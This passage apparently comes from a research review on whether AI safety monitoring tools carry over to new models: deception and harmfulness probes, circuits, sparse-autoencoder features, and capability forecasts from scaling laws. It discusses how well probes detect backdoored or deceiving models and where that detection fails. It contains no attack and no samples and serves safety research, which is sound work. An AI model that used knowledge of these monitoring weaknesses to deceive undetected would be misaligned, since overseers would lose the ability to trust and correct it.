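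A rotation of 35° does limited damage because the old direction keeps 82% (cos 35°) of the separation between the two groups. But the probes partly detected whether a request sounded harmful. On a second dataset, they flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless requests that sounded harmful. Each successor also shared its base model's architecture and starting weights. Tsatsos cites earlier work by MacDiarmid and colleagues, in which a direction that detected deliberately backdoored models worked across models with the same base but not across different bases.

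Between unrelated models, a probe first needs a common coordinate system. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, built one in three steps:

1. They ran the same few hundred example texts, called anchors, through each model.
2. They described every new text by the angles between its activations and those of the anchors.
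3. They trained a probe on these angles in one model and applied it unchanged in another.

The tests below used six models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. The scores are AUCs in percent, so guessing gives 50. For each new model, Bakker and Louizos used the probe that had transferred best among the other models.

| What the probe predicts | Same model | New model | Share of the score above 50 that remains |
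|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, MMLU (two options) | 96.2 | 96.2 | 100% |
| Correct answers, TruthfulQA (two options) | 89.1 | 73.1 | 59% |
| Unsafe responses, BeaverTails | 94.9 | 86.4 | 81% |
| Unsafe responses, Toxic-chat | 87.5 | 83.6 | 90% |

Averaged over their tasks, transferred probes kept at least 85% of the score above chance, but they did poorly on TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions. Transfer sometimes failed even when a probe trained on the new model could easily detect the same property.

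Deception probes can also transfer between model families. In *Rift* (2026), probes trained on one family detected role-played lies in another with a mean AUC of 0.933. The mean was 0.873 when the researchers stayed within one family but elicited the lies differently, so a change in how lies are elicited may reduce a probe's accuracy more than a change of model family. Neither result shows that the probes would detect a model that deceives for its own reasons.

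These studies did not isolate the effect of the optimizer. Muon tends to spread features more evenly over the available directions, which could change the angles that Bakker and Louizos rely on. For example, the activations (1, 1) and (1, −1) are 90° apart. If another network makes the first feature three times as large, they become (3, 1) and (3, −1), which are about 37° apart. Both networks hold the same information, but a probe trained on the first network's angles might give wrong results on the second.

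### Reusing circuits and features

Circuits transfer less well than probes. *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (2026) measures the overlap between two circuits as the number of connections they share divided by the number found in either. Between Pythia and Llama, the overlap was 0.61 for factual questions and 0.73 for modular arithmetic. Between two sizes of Llama, it was 0.74 and 0.82. *What, Where, and How* (2026) found that two code models had circuits for the same concepts but processed them at different depths and built them up differently over the layers. A researcher who had studied one model could therefore predict which concepts the other had circuits for, but not which layers processed them.

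Circuits that share few connections can still implement the same mechanism. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) extracted circuits from individual models using five kinds of input. The share of connections common to all five fell from 71% in a 70-million-parameter model to 14% in a 1.4-billion-parameter model, but the connections found for one kind of input largely worked for another. However, *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) found that small circuits did not always keep working when researchers moved them between a base model and its instruction-tuned version, so even ordinary fine-tuning can invalidate a detailed finding about a circuit.

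Individual features are hard to reproduce even within one model. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks activations down into many features that people can try to interpret. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same layer of Llama 3 8B, changing only the autoencoder's random seed. Only 30% of the 131,000 features were shared. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that the stable features accounted for most of the autoencoders' performance, while the unstable ones often came from the same small set of directions, divided up differently each time. Researchers may therefore do better to transfer groups of directions than single features.

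Some features transfer between models in the same family. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) moved feature-based probes from a 70-million-parameter Pythia model to a 160-million-parameter one. The probes worked reasonably well except on code and language identification, where retraining them on the same features restored their accuracy.

A new architecture is the clearest threat to circuit transfer, since changing the attention mechanism was enough to replace one addition algorithm with another. Probes only require that the information stay readable, which is a weaker condition than the circuit staying the same.

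### Forecasting abilities before training

Developers' safety frameworks tie safeguards to what a model can do. Forecasting a model's capabilities before training would let a developer prepare those safeguards in time. Such forecasts usually predict loss from compute, then task performance from loss.

Chen and colleagues, who studied models that grow during training, made such a forecast for a benchmark of 22 tasks. For each of 17 tasks, they first predicted B, the loss on the correct answers, from compute, using the same kind of power law with a floor as for ordinary loss. They then converted B to accuracy, rescaled so that guessing scores 0, with an S-shaped curve that can be written as

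accuracy = 1/(1 + e^(s(B − b)))

where b is the loss at which accuracy reaches one half and s sets the steepness. Finally, they averaged the 17 predictions and rescaled the average to estimate the full benchmark score. For their largest model the forecast was 0.384, and the actual score was 0.387.

This accuracy depended on fitting the loss curves separately for each architecture. Growth changes the scaling exponent, so a curve from the standard transformer would have underestimated the grown model's performance, and by more at larger budgets. The accuracy curves were the same for both architectures.

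The second step could still fail after another change, because a new architecture may do better or worse on a task at the same loss. Suppose s is 10 and the forecast loss equals b, so the predicted accuracy is 50%. If the new architecture lowers b by 0.1, the true accuracy will be 27%, even with a perfect loss forecast. Loss on the correct answer also doesn't show how likely the model is to choose each wrong one. If the probability of the correct option rises from 10% to 20% while that of a wrong option rises from 8% to 25%, the loss improves but the model now chooses the wrong answer. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) notes that accurate forecasts therefore have to model both probabilities. An all-or-nothing metric can also make performance appear to jump.

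Broader tests give mixed results. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reviewed existing data and found that task performance closely followed a linear scaling law in only 39% of cases. Apparently harmless changes to the setup could completely alter the trend. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trained a network to predict task performance from the losses of individual tokens and earlier accuracies. The network's mean error over 66 tasks was 1.99%, 44% lower than that of the usual S-shaped laws. But it correctly predicted which of two model configurations would finish ahead only 76.6% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

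Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and safety, includes a check on whether progress across models has accelerated. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes the method. Anthropic combines scores from hundreds of benchmarks into one index and fits two straight lines to its rise over time, one before a chosen model and one after. Progress has accelerated if the ratio of the later slope to the earlier one is above 1. For example, if the index rose by 10 points a year before the chosen model and 20 points a year after it, the ratio would be 2.

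This check detects a departure from the trend only after developers have trained the model. *Over eight months of progress in two* estimates that Anthropic made about half a year's normal progress in two months with Mythos Preview, and asks whether this was a temporary boost or the start of a faster trend, which is impossible to determine from one model. The score was also uncertain because most of the benchmarks were too easy for the model.

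### Re-measuring within one recipe

Defenders of these plans can reply that a regularity only has to hold within one developer's recipe, as long as the developer measures it again after each change. Some evidence supports this reply. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) describes task performance as generally much noisier than loss, but often predictable from compute in controlled settings. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) found that abilities in the Pythia family tended to develop after the same number of tokens in models of different sizes. A developer could then use a small model trained with the same recipe to decide when to inspect the large one.

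Forecasts seem to need a manageable amount of compute. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* describes two-step forecasts based on a series of small models that together use about 1% of the target run's compute. For a target run of 10^25 FLOPs, the small models would use about 10^23, which is still about 80 times the compute of Chen and colleagues' largest run. Checking ten changes separately would take about 10% of the target run's compute, and changes that interact would need further runs.

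A forecast based on small models may miss an ability that appears only at a larger scale. If performance stays at chance until the loss falls below some threshold, and every small model's loss is above it, the fitted curve contains no information about performance below that threshold. A series of pretraining runs also does not cover later reinforcement learning. And if training is highly path dependent, even a good forecast of the average run may not describe the one large model the developer trains.

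Retraining a probe takes much less compute, since a few hundred labeled examples can be enough. Researchers can label harmful requests, but to label real deception they would have to know when the new model was deceiving them. Transferring a probe from the old model avoids this problem, but again relies on the two models being compatible.

Re-measuring a regularity also requires access to the training recipe and the model's internals. Outside researchers who work on public models usually have neither for a company's newest system, so they cannot check whether their findings still apply to it.
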